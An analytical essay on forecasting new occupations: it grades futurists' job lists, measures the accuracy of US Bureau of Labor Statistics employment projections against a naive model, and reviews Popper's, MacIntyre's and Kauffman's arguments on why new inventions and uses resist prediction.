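The list got four, one or all nine of its predictions right, depending on the grading rule. Four of the nine jobs exist and five are false positives. Three of those four were already under way when the list came out, so counting only new jobs leaves one, the virtual clutter organiser, who tidies other people's email and files. A more generous grader could pass all nine by counting prosthetists as body part makers, podcasters as narrowcasters, online tutors as avatar managers, and so on.

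Of the listed jobs, personal brander and narrowcaster look most like forecasts of influencers. Talwar and Hancock's personal brander is an image consultant who advises clients on how they come across on blogs and Twitter, watches for bad publicity, and writes posts for premium clients. An influencer might hire one. The narrowcaster is closer to an influencer in some ways, because he works with advertisers, studies audience figures and talks to customers on social media. But he assembles programming to suit each customer's preferences, mostly from other people's material, and customers don't tune in to hear about him.

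Even under a looser standard for a match, the list would show little foresight. Talwar and Hancock dated both jobs to 2010, the year of publication, when YouTube and advertisers were already paying amateurs. Personal branding was already a familiar idea too. Carroll (2010), another futurist, announced the rise of the "personal brand app" that same month in the forecast *Key 2010 Trend*. Showing foresight about influencers in 2010 would have required predicting how many there would be, and Talwar and Hancock gave no employment figures for any job.

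They said they had included current jobs that might grow, so the early dates are less embarrassing than they look. The futurists they asked for comments also named social media among the fields likely to create many jobs, and were right about the field as a whole.

A few of the odder names on the list turned out to describe real jobs. Respondents to Talwar and Hancock's survey ranked "Quarantine Enforcer" as the least popular career of the twenty. In 2020 governments hired guards to keep travellers in hotel rooms, but most of that work had ended within about three years. The forecast would have counted as correct in 2021 but probably not in 2026. "Authorised Narcotics Salesman" fairly describes someone who sells cannabis in a licensed shop, although California's medical dispensaries already employed such people in 2010. Teleportation specialists and terraformers of the Moon do not yet exist.

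### Errors that recur

Many entries on these lists are old job titles with a new word in front. Talwar and Hancock's long list has six entries related to space, including space tour guides and space architects, and three related to robots, including a robot mechanic and a robot counsellor. Slayter (2016), in *11 Really Cool Jobs That Don’t Exist Today, But Will Soon*, did much the same with drones and self-driving cars. Her advice on which present-day experience would prepare readers for each job shows that she based the new jobs on existing ones. She wrote that fleet managers could become drone managers, air traffic controllers could direct company drones, and mechanics could repair self-driving cars.

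Some of these forecasts were right. Organisations employ people to manage their drones, and robotaxi companies employ technicians. But the method can only produce variations on existing jobs, and it makes them sound newer than they are. It also depends on the technology arriving. If space tourism stays tiny, the forecasts of space pilots, architects and tour guides will all be wrong, so the six space entries are closer to one prediction than six.

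Forecasters also tend to predict new jobs from laboratory research and overlook changes in what people enjoy and how they pay for it. Talwar and Hancock's list of 110 includes none of Slayter's examples of recent new jobs: app developer, social media director and Uber driver. People have driven strangers for money for about as long as there have been carriages, and phones with maps were on sale before 2010. The new part of Uber driving was the business arrangement, which research on nanotechnology would not have revealed: a company matched drivers with passengers, set the fare and took a share.

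Talwar and Hancock came close to predicting influencers in their notes on electronic media. They observed that the web gave ordinary people a voice, citing Twitter in Iran as an example, and that it would create many marketing jobs. They did not ask whether marketers might pay those ordinary people. Most of the jobs they linked to the growth of electronic media, such as privacy consultants and virtual clutter organisers, involve managing, protecting or personalising what people receive.

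The choice of survey respondents may not have helped. The 486 respondents came largely through futurists' networks, and 60 percent were between 41 and 60 years old. They put "Personal Brander" among the five roles they would least like to see materialise, and expected the old-age wellness manager to create the most jobs. They may turn out to be right about the number of jobs in an ageing population, but this group was unlikely to predict well what teenagers would want to watch.

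Forecasters also have products to sell. Slayter's article first appeared on Monster, a recruitment site, and the first job on its list, chief productivity officer, came from the co-chief executive of a company that makes timesheet software. He may have been sincere, but someone who works on timesheets all day is likely to overestimate how many other people will have jobs devoted to them.

All these errors are hard to pin down because the forecasts lack numbers. Slayter wrote that her eleven jobs "could very likely exist" within a couple of decades, without saying whether ten people or a million would hold each one. *21 jobs of the future*, which the consulting firm Cognizant published in 2017, was bolder. It picked 21 jobs from hundreds of ideas and promised that these would emerge within ten years and become "cornerstones of the future of work". The word "cornerstones" suggests many workers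 but gives no minimum number to check. The report left out 3-D printing engineers as too far in the future, although engineers had been working on 3-D printers since the 1980s.

Some forecasters have given up on naming future jobs. The Institute for the Future (IFTF), a Californian forecasting organisation, told readers not to believe anyone who claimed to predict categories of future jobs, and offered to discuss useful skills instead. Thierer (2023), in *Can We Predict the Jobs & Skills Needed for the AI Era?*, argues that past forecasters lacked even the vocabulary to describe later jobs. He cites the employment site Glassdoor's 2022 ranking of the best American jobs and suggests that an economist in 1980 might have thought a "full stack engineer" was a train conductor.

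Most of the ten jobs in the ranking involve writing software, running computer systems or analysing data. People did all three for a living in 1980, so the economist might have been puzzled by the title but less so by the work. Thierer's example is good evidence that job names are unpredictable, but much weaker evidence that the activities were. Talwar and Hancock had "Data Miner" on their list twelve years before "Data Scientist" came third in Glassdoor's ranking.

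### The scores together

| Prediction | Published and horizon | Jobs named | Exist in 2026 | Best level reached | Large new work missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1960, for 1985 | 5 broad kinds of work | All 5, none of them new | Broad group | Every specific new occupation (he named none) |
| Goldhaber | 1996–97, no date | None, but 1 activity | Yes | Activity, in part | Paid recommendation of products |
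| Talwar and Hancock | 2010, to 2030 | 110, with 20 profiled | 4 of the 9 graded, at most 1 of them new | Activity, mostly for work already under way | Influencers, drivers and couriers working through apps |
| Slayter | 2016, to about 2036 | 11 | At least 3, with ten years to go | Activity | People paid to write and grade examples for AI systems |
| *21 jobs of the future* | 2017, to 2027 | 21 | Not yet due | Not yet due | Not yet due |

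Slayter's three clear successes so far are drone managers, technicians for self-driving cars, and end-of-life coaches, who help dying people and their families to plan. Some people already worked as end-of-life coaches in 2016. More of her predictions may still come true, since the two decades they cover are only half over.

Simon and Goldhaber look better than the later forecasters, but the comparison is unfair to the later ones. Scholars still read a forecast from 1960 because its author was eminent and it turned out well, while most of that year's poor forecasts are out of print. Almost anything posted in 2010 or 2016 is still easy to find online, including the predictions that failed. The table therefore can't show that forecasting has got worse, or what share of all predictions come true.

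The writers also had different aims. Talwar and Hancock wanted to encourage children to think about science, and a body part maker serves that purpose better than an internet installer. Dull jobs are less likely to appear on a list that has to hold a reader's interest, though a new job that employs many people may well be dull. Grading such a list as a serious forecast is a bit harsh, but it is reasonable when people cite the list as evidence about the future of work. A low score then reflects the list's aim to entertain as well as the limits of foresight.

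### Grading by rules fixed in advance

Generous matching is the easiest of these problems to reduce, because the grader can write down what counts as success before looking at what happened. For an influencer, the rule might require a person who earns most of their income from an audience built online, with advertisers as the main payers. Goldhaber's forecast would then fail the advertiser requirement, and "personal brander" would fail the audience requirement even though the name suggests an influencer. If two graders work separately, their disagreements about doubtful cases can show how much the grading still depends on judgement.

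The rules need to cover omissions as well. Two proportions are useful:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{new jobs correctly named}}{\text{all jobs named}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{new jobs correctly named}}{\text{all large new jobs that appeared}}$$

Talwar and Hancock's precision on the nine graded profiles is at best 1 in 9. Measuring recall requires a list of the new jobs that became large. A list drawn up from memory would favour the surprising ones, so an independent record, such as the titles that the Census Bureau adds to its index, is a better starting point.

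A grader can also apply the rules to a control list, made by choosing ordinary occupations at random and adding "virtual", "robot" or "space" to each. The grader marks these invented jobs alongside the real predictions without knowing which is which. If 40 percent of the real predictions pass and 35 percent of the invented ones do, the forecaster has done only slightly better than random combinations of words.

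Probabilities would make the grading sharper still. A standard measure, the Brier score, is the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the job exists on the due date and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Talwar and Hancock had given each of the nine jobs an 80 percent chance, and take 2026 as the due date. Four exist and five don't, so they would have scored

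$$\frac{4 \times (0.8-1)^2 + 5 \times (0.8-0)^2}{9} \approx 0.37$$

Someone who knew nothing and gave every job a 50 percent chance would have scored 0.25, which is better. But a cautious forecaster could beat both scores, without foreseeing anything, by giving high probabilities to the three jobs that already existed and low ones to the rest. To prevent this, the grader would have to decide on the day the list came out which jobs did not yet exist, and score those separately.

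## Official employment projections, checked against outcomes

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) makes predictions that are much easier to check than the futurists' lists. Every year it projects how many jobs each of about 800 occupations will have in ten years, and it has compared most of its past projections with what happened. Careers advisers, colleges and state governments use the projections to plan.

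BLS calls the figures projections because they show what would follow from stated assumptions, such as full employment in the final year. But students who use them to choose a course are treating them as forecasts, so it is fair to judge them that way.

### How BLS projects an occupation

BLS's *Employment Projections*, a chapter of its methods handbook, describes six steps. Economists first project the labour force, from population estimates and the proportion of each age group that works or looks for work. They then project the size of the whole economy, what people and organisations will buy, how much each industry will produce, and how many workers it will need. Finally, they divide each industry's jobs among occupations.

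For this last step, BLS uses a table called the National Employment Matrix, which covers about 300 industries and 800 occupations (*Employment Projections Data Overview*). *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay 2020) gives the airline industry as an example. In 2019, flight attendants made up 25.8 percent of its workers, pilots and flight engineers 16.1 percent, and ticket agents 13.9 percent. If airlines employ 10 percent more people and these shares hold, the number of airline workers in each occupation also grows by 10 percent.

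An occupation's share of an industry's employment rarely stays constant, so BLS economists adjust it after reading articles, interviewing experts and studying past data. For instance, they expect compensation and benefits managers to generally become a smaller share of employment because companies are automating or outsourcing the work. But they raise the managers' share in accounting and payroll firms, which take on some of the outsourced work.

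In symbols, if $N_i$ is the projected number of jobs in industry $i$ and $s_{io}$ is the expected share of occupation $o$ in that industry, the projection for the occupation is

$$E_o = \sum_i N_i \, s_{io}$$

For example, in an invented economy with two industries, advertising grows from 100,000 jobs to 120,000 over ten years, and television shrinks from 200,000 to 180,000.

| Occupation | Share of advertising jobs | Share of television jobs | Total jobs |
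|---|---|---|---|
| Video editors | 5% → 10% | 20% → 25% | 45,000 → 57,000 |
| Sales agents | 20% → 18% | 10% → 9% | 40,000 → 37,800 |
| Everyone else | 75% → 72% | 70% → 66% | 215,000 → 205,200 |

The projection for video editors is 10 percent of 120,000 plus 25 percent of 180,000, or 57,000. The number of video editors rises by 27 percent although total employment stays at 300,000.

Suppose that 6,000 people in this economy begin to live on fees for posting online. They have no occupational code, so the table has no row for them. Survey staff must classify them as something else, perhaps as video editors, which would overstate the number of video editors by 6,000. The economists could not easily have added a row in advance. They would have had to predict the new occupation, estimate its share of each industry's jobs, and reduce the shares of other occupations to keep each industry's total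 at 100 percent.

The real table for the years when influencers appeared has the same gap. *Employment by occupation, 2006 and projected 2016* (2007) shows total employment rising from 150.6 million to 166.2 million, with one row for each coded occupation but none for users who received a share of YouTube's revenue. It came out in November 2007, six months after YouTube began sharing revenue with selected users and a month before the company opened the scheme to applications.

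This is more a limit of the method than an oversight. The Cleveland Fed (2026), a regional arm of the US central bank, notes that the projections are not designed to predict rapid changes, such as new technologies that emerge suddenly.

### The results for 2014–24

The latest scorecard is BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24. BLS got the direction of change right for 86 percent of occupational groups. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most occupations grow when the economy does. Of the 22 major groups, 18 grew, so someone who predicted growth for all of them would have been right 82 percent of the time. (The 86 percent probably refers to a finer breakdown. BLS projected two declines among the 22 groups and four occurred, and no combination of those numbers gives 86 percent.)

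BLS projected far too little growth. It expected occupations to grow by 6.5 percent on average, but they grew by 12.9 percent. It expected ten of the major occupational groups to grow by between 4.5 and 8.5 percent, but only one did. It expected six to grow faster than that, but fourteen did. BLS attributes the difference partly to the recovery from the 2007–09 recession and partly to the expansion after the pandemic.

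Some of the errors started with the industry projections. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* reports that transportation and warehousing had 6.7 million jobs in 2024, compared with a projected 4.8 million. Online shopping probably explains much of the difference. BLS also expected the information sector, which includes publishing and broadcasting, to shrink, but it grew.

When total employment turns out higher than expected, the projections for most occupations will be too low. Evaluators therefore compare each occupation's share of employment instead of its number of jobs. A standard measure is the dissimilarity index, which Stekler and Thomas (2005), in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*, define as

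$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \left| f_i - a_i \right|$$

where $f_i$ is occupation $i$'s projected share of employment and $a_i$ is its actual share. The sum counts each misplaced job twice, once in the occupation that has too many and once in the occupation that has too few, so the formula halves it. $D$ is the percentage of jobs that one would have to move between occupations to make the projection match the outcome.

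Suppose the invented economy ends the decade with 20 percent of its workers editing video, 12 percent selling and 68 percent doing something else. The projected shares were 19, 12.6 and 68.4 percent. The absolute errors add up to 2 percentage points, so $D$ is 1. A naive model that kept every occupation at its original share would have predicted 15, 13.3 and 71.7 percent. Its absolute errors add up to 10 points, so $D$ is 5.

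BLS had a much smaller advantage over the naive model in the real economy. Across all detailed occupations, its errors for 2014–24 add up to 19.6 points, compared with 21.1 for the naive model. Halving these totals gives indexes of 9.8 and about 10.6. In an economy of roughly 170 million jobs, that means BLS placed about 16.7 million in the wrong occupation and the naive model about 17.9 million. BLS was closer in 475 occupations and the naive model in 345.

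BLS's economic models, interviews and research reduced the error by 1.5 points out of 21.1, or about 7 percent, compared with a naive model that assumes the mix of occupations will not change. The naive model's error equals the amount by which the mix did change. Part of that measured change comes from survey noise and recoding, which nobody could have predicted, so the 7 percent figure slightly understates BLS's skill, but the improvement is still small.

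The gain was also concentrated in a few places, as these errors in employment shares show.

| Major group | BLS error (points) | Naive model's error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Office and administrative support | 1.44 | 2.07 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Computer and mathematical | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Management | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| Healthcare support | 0.46 | 0.02 |
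| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| All 22 groups | 9.6 | 11.5 |

The first three groups account for almost nine-tenths of BLS's overall advantage. All three were following familiar trends, as factories and offices needed fewer people and an ageing population needed more care.

The naive model did better for arts and media, the group that contains the occupation code the Treasury matched to influencers. Both errors were small, about 100,000 jobs for BLS and 34,000 for the naive model. The naive model's small error means that the group's share of employment barely changed in ten years. Deighton and Kornfeld's estimate implies 1.3 million additional creator jobs between 2020 and 2024. If official surveys had counted all of those jobs in this group, its share would have risen by about three-quarters of a percentage point.

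There are several possible reasons why it didn't. Losses in other media jobs may have offset the new ones. Someone who teaches during the day and makes videos in the evenings counts as a teacher, because BLS stopped including second jobs in its projections in 2008. Deighton and Kornfeld's estimate may also overstate the growth in creator jobs. We can't tell from the official data how much each reason matters, but perfectly predicting the rise of influencers would have barely improved a forecaster's accuracy by this measure.

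### Occupations that disappear from the score

Evaluators can compare a projection with an outcome only if both use the same list of occupations. Statistical agencies periodically revise the list, and BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* describes two ways to handle the changes.

In evaluating its 2012–22 projections, BLS compared only occupations whose codes matched one to one between the two years, which left out everyone working in an occupation whose code had changed. This is a sensible way to avoid mistaking code changes for forecasting errors, but it excludes some of the most interesting cases, since codes sometimes change because the work has changed. The evaluation therefore couldn't show whether BLS had anticipated new occupations.

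For 2014–24, BLS mapped the old occupation codes to the new ones so that it could include all workers. Where the agencies had merged occupations, it added their jobs together. Where they had split an occupation, it divided the jobs using ratios from earlier employment data.

Suppose a hypothetical occupation code with 100,000 workers later splits into 90,000 ordinary analysts and 10,000 specialists of a new kind. If the old projection was for 120,000 workers, evaluators divide it in the same ratio, into 108,000 analysts and 12,000 specialists. If there turn out to be 60,000 specialists, the score will include the 48,000 difference as an error. But BLS never projected 12,000 specialists. Evaluators calculated that number after the split, so even a good match would not show that anyone had foreseen the specialty.

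Older evaluations left out many more occupations. Wyatt (2010), in *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections*, could include only about half of them because BLS had changed its classification since making the projections. The number of managers appeared to fall from 8.3 million in 1998 to 5.9 million in 2006, and Wyatt thought the most likely cause was the new, stricter definitions. Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri (1997) report in *1995 BLS Projections* that BLS never scored its 1982–95 projections for occupations because the classification had changed too much.

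### The record in earlier decades

Earlier editions of the *Occupational Projections Evaluation* cover 2002–12, 2004–14, 2006–16, 2008–18 and 2012–22. BLS skipped 2010–20 because the pandemic distorted the 2020 data. The last three columns of the table use the dissimilarity index for detailed occupations, which BLS did not publish for 2002–12.

| Decade | Right about growth or decline | Growth projected | Actual growth | Jobs misplaced by BLS | Jobs misplaced by naive model | Reduction in error |
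|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–12 | 84% | 14.8% | 0.9% | – | – | – |
| 2004–14 | 82% | 13.0% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 7.8% | 13% |
| 2006–16 | 78% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 8% |
| 2008–18 | 78% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 7.4% | 7.9% | 7% |
| 2012–22 | 77% | 10.8% | 13.2% | 8.6% | 8.9% | 4% |
| 2014–24 | 86% | 6.5% | 12.9% | 9.8% | 10.6% | 7% |

BLS projections were more accurate than the naive model in all five comparisons, by between 4 and 13 percent. The decades overlap and several include the same recession, so the comparisons are not independent. The rise in misplaced jobs does not prove that forecasting has got worse, because the mix of occupations may have changed faster and the 2014–24 figures include recoded occupations that the earlier ones left out.

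The naive model was also more accurate than the BLS projections for arts and media as a whole in 2012–22. BLS was slightly more accurate for that group in the four earlier evaluations, but those evaluations added up the errors for each occupation within the group, so they are only roughly comparable with the 2012–22 result.

BLS advises readers to focus more on the direction and relative size of projected changes than on exact values. Its record is weaker on relative size than on direction. In the four evaluations from 2002–12 to 2008–18, BLS was right 52 to 58 percent of the time about which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole.

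Stekler and Thomas found similarly mixed results in the projections for 1988–2000. The dissimilarity index for 338 occupations was 7.64 for BLS, 9 percent lower than the naive model's 8.43. Of the 20 occupations that BLS expected to grow fastest, only six were among the 20 that actually grew fastest. Its broader ranking was more useful. Of the 67 occupations it placed in the fastest-growing fifth, 32 ended up there, compared with about 13 expected by chance, and six ended up in the slowest-growing fifth.

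A projection can also come close because its errors partly cancel out. BLS projected a labour force of 148.9 million for 2006, and the actual number was 151.4 million. According to Wyatt, the Census Bureau had underestimated the adult population by 7.6 million, mostly by expecting too little immigration, but BLS had overestimated the share of adults who would work. BLS was much further off on construction, which it expected to add 500,000 jobs over the decade. The industry added 2.1 million during the housing bubble.

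In *The quality of BLS projections*, Rosenthal (1999) reviewed 50 years of changing methods and concluded that BLS had projected broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate.

### Underestimating the size of change

In *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (2024), Ethan Heppner finds that BLS often gets the direction of change right but has underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. In his most striking case, the number of data scientists grew by 553 percent, against a projection of 23 percent. The official classification had no code for data scientists until 2018, so the projection was presumably for an older category that included them.

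He also finds that BLS expected retail sales employment to stay stable when it was about to fall, and expected the long decline in secretarial jobs to level off. Its projections for healthcare were more accurate.

BLS made a similar mistake with typists. In 1984 its analysts correctly expected word processors to reduce the demand for typists, but typing jobs fell by more than they projected, according to Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri's evaluation. By contrast, Stekler and Thomas cite an earlier finding that some errors for 1988–2000 arose because BLS expected automation that never came, so those occupations grew more than it had projected.

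A good forecaster should also be somewhat cautious, and the less they know, the closer their best guess should be to the average. Someone asked today for the temperature in Chicago on a particular day next July should guess close to the July average, even though the day will probably be hotter or cooler. Their forecasts for many such days would vary much less than the actual temperatures.

The accuracy of past BLS projections gives a rough estimate of how cautious they should be. Atalay found that the projections accounted for 25.6 percent of the variation in how fast occupations' shares of the workforce grew between 2010 and 2019, and 16.3 percent in the previous decade, which correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.4. To minimise squared error, forecasts with those correlations should vary only 0.5 or 0.4 times as much as the outcomes. They would then understate the typical change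 by a factor of 2 to 2.5, which is close to what Heppner found.

The underestimate mostly reflects how little anyone can know about particular occupations ten years ahead. Bolder projections would have been right about data scientists but badly wrong about some other occupation. Heppner's suggestion that BLS publish ranges seems better than asking it to project larger changes. A student would have learned more from a projection of 5 to 300 percent growth for data scientists than from the single figure of 23 percent.

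### Frey and Osborne's list

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. They concluded that 47 percent of employment was at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two.

Atalay describes their method. They first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, with advice from experts in machine learning. They then used a government database of each occupation's skills and activities to find what distinguished the two groups. The occupations they considered safe required originality, persuasion, negotiation, care for others and an understanding of people's reactions. They used these characteristics to calculate a probability of automation for each of the 702 occupations. Production, office work and transportation came out at high risk, and education and healthcare at low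 risk.

Like the BLS table, their list could not include occupations that did not yet exist. It was a forecast of the possible decline of existing work, so even perfect accuracy would not show how many new jobs would replace the old ones.

Frey and Osborne's list was a fairly good guide to which occupations would do badly. Between 2010 and 2019, the occupations they considered automatable grew significantly more slowly than average. Their probabilities accounted for 18.5 percent of the variation in growth, compared with 25.6 percent for the BLS projections. Adding their probabilities to the BLS projections explained a further 8.3 percent, so Frey and Osborne had identified something that BLS had missed or understated. Telemarketing may be an example. In 2010, BLS projected that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7 percent over the decade, but it fell by almost half.

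The comparison slightly favors Frey and Osborne, since three of the nine years had passed when their paper came out. Their probabilities also correlated strongly with a simpler measure of how routine each occupation was (0.79, where 1 is a perfect match). Economists had been saying for years that computers replace routine work, and that older idea may explain much of the list's success.

Later figures are mixed for the occupational groups that Frey and Osborne rated at high risk. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of employment in office and administrative support fell by about two percentage points, and the share in production fell by 0.8 of a point. The share in transportation and material moving changed by only 0.2 of a point. The Daily Herald reported that the number of customer service representatives fell by 4.8 percent in the year to May 2025, and the number of general secretaries fell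 by 1.8 percent.

Total American employment grew by 10.9 percent between 2015 and 2025, although many people had read Frey and Osborne's paper as predicting the loss of 47 percent of jobs. Frey and Osborne estimated what computers could do, not how soon employers would adopt them, and the second of their two decades runs until the early 2030s. So far, their ranking of occupations has matched outcomes better than the popular reading of the 47 percent figure.

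The assumption that originality protects jobs from automation already looks doubtful, because AI systems now write, draw and produce video. BLS includes arts and media among the groups where it expects AI's effects to be concentrated.

### The projections for 2025–35

In *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, BLS projects that total employment will rise from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. This 3.5 percent growth is about a third of the previous decade's rate. Private healthcare and social assistance would supply 2.2 million of the 5.9 million new jobs.

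| Major group | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|
| Healthcare support | +13.3% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | +8.0% |
| Computer and mathematical | +7.3% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | +1.5% |
| Production | −0.4% |
| Sales | −1.4% |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% |

The occupations projected to grow fastest are nurse practitioners (41 percent), solar panel installers (36.5 percent) and data scientists (34.6 percent), according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* (2026). Fast growth can still mean few new jobs, as solar installers would gain only 11,300, against 137,800 for nurse practitioners. In 2035, BLS will be able to check its projection for data scientists directly because they now have their own occupational code, which influencers still lack.

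Past results suggest that BLS's projections of growth in healthcare and decline in office work are much more reliable than its projection of total growth. The healthcare and office projections continue trends that BLS has projected well before. In the six evaluations since 2002–12, however, its figure for average growth has been anywhere from 14 points too high to 6 points too low, and either error would exceed the 3.5 percent now projected.

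BLS expects AI to add jobs in some industries. It projects that data centres and related services will grow by 25.1 percent, adding 120,400 jobs, and that their demand for electricity will create work in power generation. Elsewhere, it expects AI to reduce some occupations' share of an industry's jobs. BLS's *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* had already projected a decline in customer service representatives.

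The size of these adjustments depends on BLS's assumption, stated in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, that productivity and technology will advance at about their historical pace. BLS departs from past trends only where it finds convincing evidence. It argues that the assumption has usually worked because employers take time to adopt new tools, but concedes that AI could speed up technological progress.

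This policy was reasonable for word processors, though even then BLS underestimated the loss of typists. It is riskier now because, if AI spreads through offices much faster than earlier software did, the projections will be wrong in the same direction for many occupations at once. BLS lists computing among the fields that AI will affect most, yet still expects it to grow twice as fast as employment overall. That could be right if cheaper software leads companies to want much more of it, but if demand does not keep up, many students will have trained for jobs that don't exist.

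BLS has added a separate table that sorts 831 occupations by how exposed they are to AI. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the table combines three studies of what AI could do in each occupation with two records of what people use AI for, one from Anthropic's Claude and one from Microsoft's Copilot. BLS ranks the occupations within each source, takes one median rank for the studies and another for the records, and groups the results into four categories from low to very high. TechInformed reported that 206 occupations, about a quarter, are in the highest category, including web developers and customer service representatives.

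BLS warns that the categories do not forecast employment. High exposure may mean that AI replaces people in an occupation or makes them more productive. The three studies also consider only what AI could do by mid-2023, and most of the five sources leave out image and video generation, which matters a great deal for people who make videos.

Because the categories are relative, they can't show whether AI is becoming more important overall. If AI could do twice as much of the work in every occupation, the ranking would stay the same. The sources also score the tasks and abilities required in existing occupations, so an occupation that AI creates will have no exposure score until someone gives it an occupational code.

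## Why unknown categories are hard to foresee: arguments and experiments

Neither the futurists' lists nor the BLS table had an entry for people who earn a living by posting online. More imagination might have helped the futurists, and different rules might have helped BLS. But some philosophers have argued that certain inventions are logically impossible to predict, however careful the forecaster. Psychologists have also found that people give too little weight to possibilities that nobody has listed for them, even familiar ones.

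### Popper and the growth of knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked the idea that social scientists could discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. According to the online essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper had worked out the book's main arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. He later added what he considered a refutation:

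1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The first premise is easy to accept for jobs. Nobody could work as a solar electrician before somebody had invented the solar cell.

Popper meant the second premise as a point of logic, not as pessimism about forecasters. If you could work out in 1995 exactly what a scientist would discover in 2005, you would already know it in 1995, and it would no longer be a discovery of 2005. Making the predictor cleverer doesn't help, because a machine that calculated its own future results would have those results as soon as it finished the calculation.

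This rules out knowing in advance what a discovery will be, but people can still expect one to be made. In the late 1990s, chip makers published timetables of how small transistors would become over the next fifteen years, and marked the steps for which nobody yet had a solution. Anyone who used those timetables to predict cheap, powerful phones was predicting a result of discoveries that had not yet been made.

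The conclusion is also broader than the premises allow, since they show at most that nobody can predict the part of history that depends on new knowledge. Popper accepted this, and said that economists could still predict what would happen under given conditions. Mises Wire, an economics site, mentions a similar defence of Marx, which is that he described tendencies and made no unconditional predictions. BLS's projections are also conditional.

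In *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, Lagerspetz (2004) defends Popper against some critics but concludes that Popper's argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism. The first premise of Popper's argument looks like a general claim about what drives history, and it has to hold for the future as well as the past. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, the futures researcher Sandberg (2021) also thinks Popper's critique goes too far, and asks which long-range predictions remain possible.

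### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with an example he credited to Popper. Two people are talking in the Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it by describing it.

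The example depends on how detailed the prediction is. If he had predicted only that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads, he would have been right without inventing anything.

The argument also concerns the idea of the wheel, not its use. After the conversation, the speaker could still predict that half the tribe would own carts in twenty years, and be wrong. In 1945, Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites in fixed positions above the equator. His description was still a forecast, because the first such satellite did not reach that orbit until 1964.

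Most occupations depend more on many people taking up an idea than on someone thinking of it. A writer in 1995 who described a person filming herself at home, building a following and charging a cosmetics company for a recommendation would have invented a business idea, but hundreds of thousands of people would still not have been doing it for a living. The wheel argument can explain why few people had the idea, but it cannot show that someone who had it could not have forecast the job.

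Popper's version applies to the influencer only loosely, because the job depended on little science that was unknown in 1995. The web, digital cameras and mobile phones already existed. Nobody yet knew which companies would start, how they would choose to make money, or what audiences would enjoy watching. MacIntyre addresses these unknowns with separate arguments that people cannot predict decisions they have yet to make, that they try to outguess one another, and that accidents matter. For example, YouTube's founders could hardly have known in 2005 what share of advertising revenue they would offer users in 2007.

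These arguments imply that the name of a future occupation is very hard to predict and that the details of the activity are fairly hard to predict. They apply much less to forecasts of a broad group or a total amount. Someone can predict that media and marketing will employ a larger share of Americans by extending a trend, without describing any invention. MacIntyre listed statistical regularities among the things that make social life partly predictable. A big enough discovery could break the trend, and nobody can predict when that will happen, so a forecast of the total is still possible but uncertain, as most forecasts are.

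### Kauffman's screwdriver

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that nobody can list in advance everything people might do with an object they already have. His example in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) is a screwdriver, which has an indefinite number of uses with no natural order, so no step-by-step procedure could find them all. A later commentary, *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (2014), adds that many innovations are new uses of old objects. For example, someone might tie the screwdriver to a stick, spear fish with it, and rent the spear to local people for 5 percent of the catch.

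Someone who listed everything a screwdriver can physically do might include spearing fish but would probably miss the business of renting out the spear, which is as much a part of the innovation as the spear itself. Similarly, an engineer could have listed what a camera phone does and left out an influencer's contract with a cosmetics company.

Kauffman calls the set of states one step away from the present the "adjacent possible". *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) argues that once lungfish existed, the swim bladder was in the adjacent possible, although nobody could have said so beforehand. The swim bladder then provided a new niche, which opened further possibilities. *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024) applies the idea to complex systems in general, where each step changes the set of possible states and even the rules by which the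 system moves between them. Jobs open niches in a similar way. Once bloggers had audiences that advertisers wanted to reach, other people could earn a living as the bloggers' agents.

In *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009), Kauffman concludes that nobody can assign probabilities to the future uses of an organ or a tool, because nobody has a list of all the possible uses. By contrast, if you toss a coin 10,000 times, you know all 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible sequences of heads and tails in advance and can give each a probability.

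This goes too far, because a forecaster who can't list every outcome, and so can't give each one a probability, can still give probabilities to broader categories. For example, the forecaster can estimate the probability that some new use of the phone will employ at least 10,000 people by 2010, and the remaining probability covers every other future. Insurers do something similar when they sell "all risks" policies, which cover damage from any cause that the contract doesn't exclude. They set the price from past claims, without a list of the possible causes.

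Kauffman's claim also concerns *all* possible uses, while forecasters usually need only a few important ones, such as turning screws in the case of a screwdriver, which is what most buyers do with it. He supports the claim largely by challenging readers to list every use. Nobody can, which is good evidence that people can't foresee them all, but weaker evidence that no method could ever find a new one.

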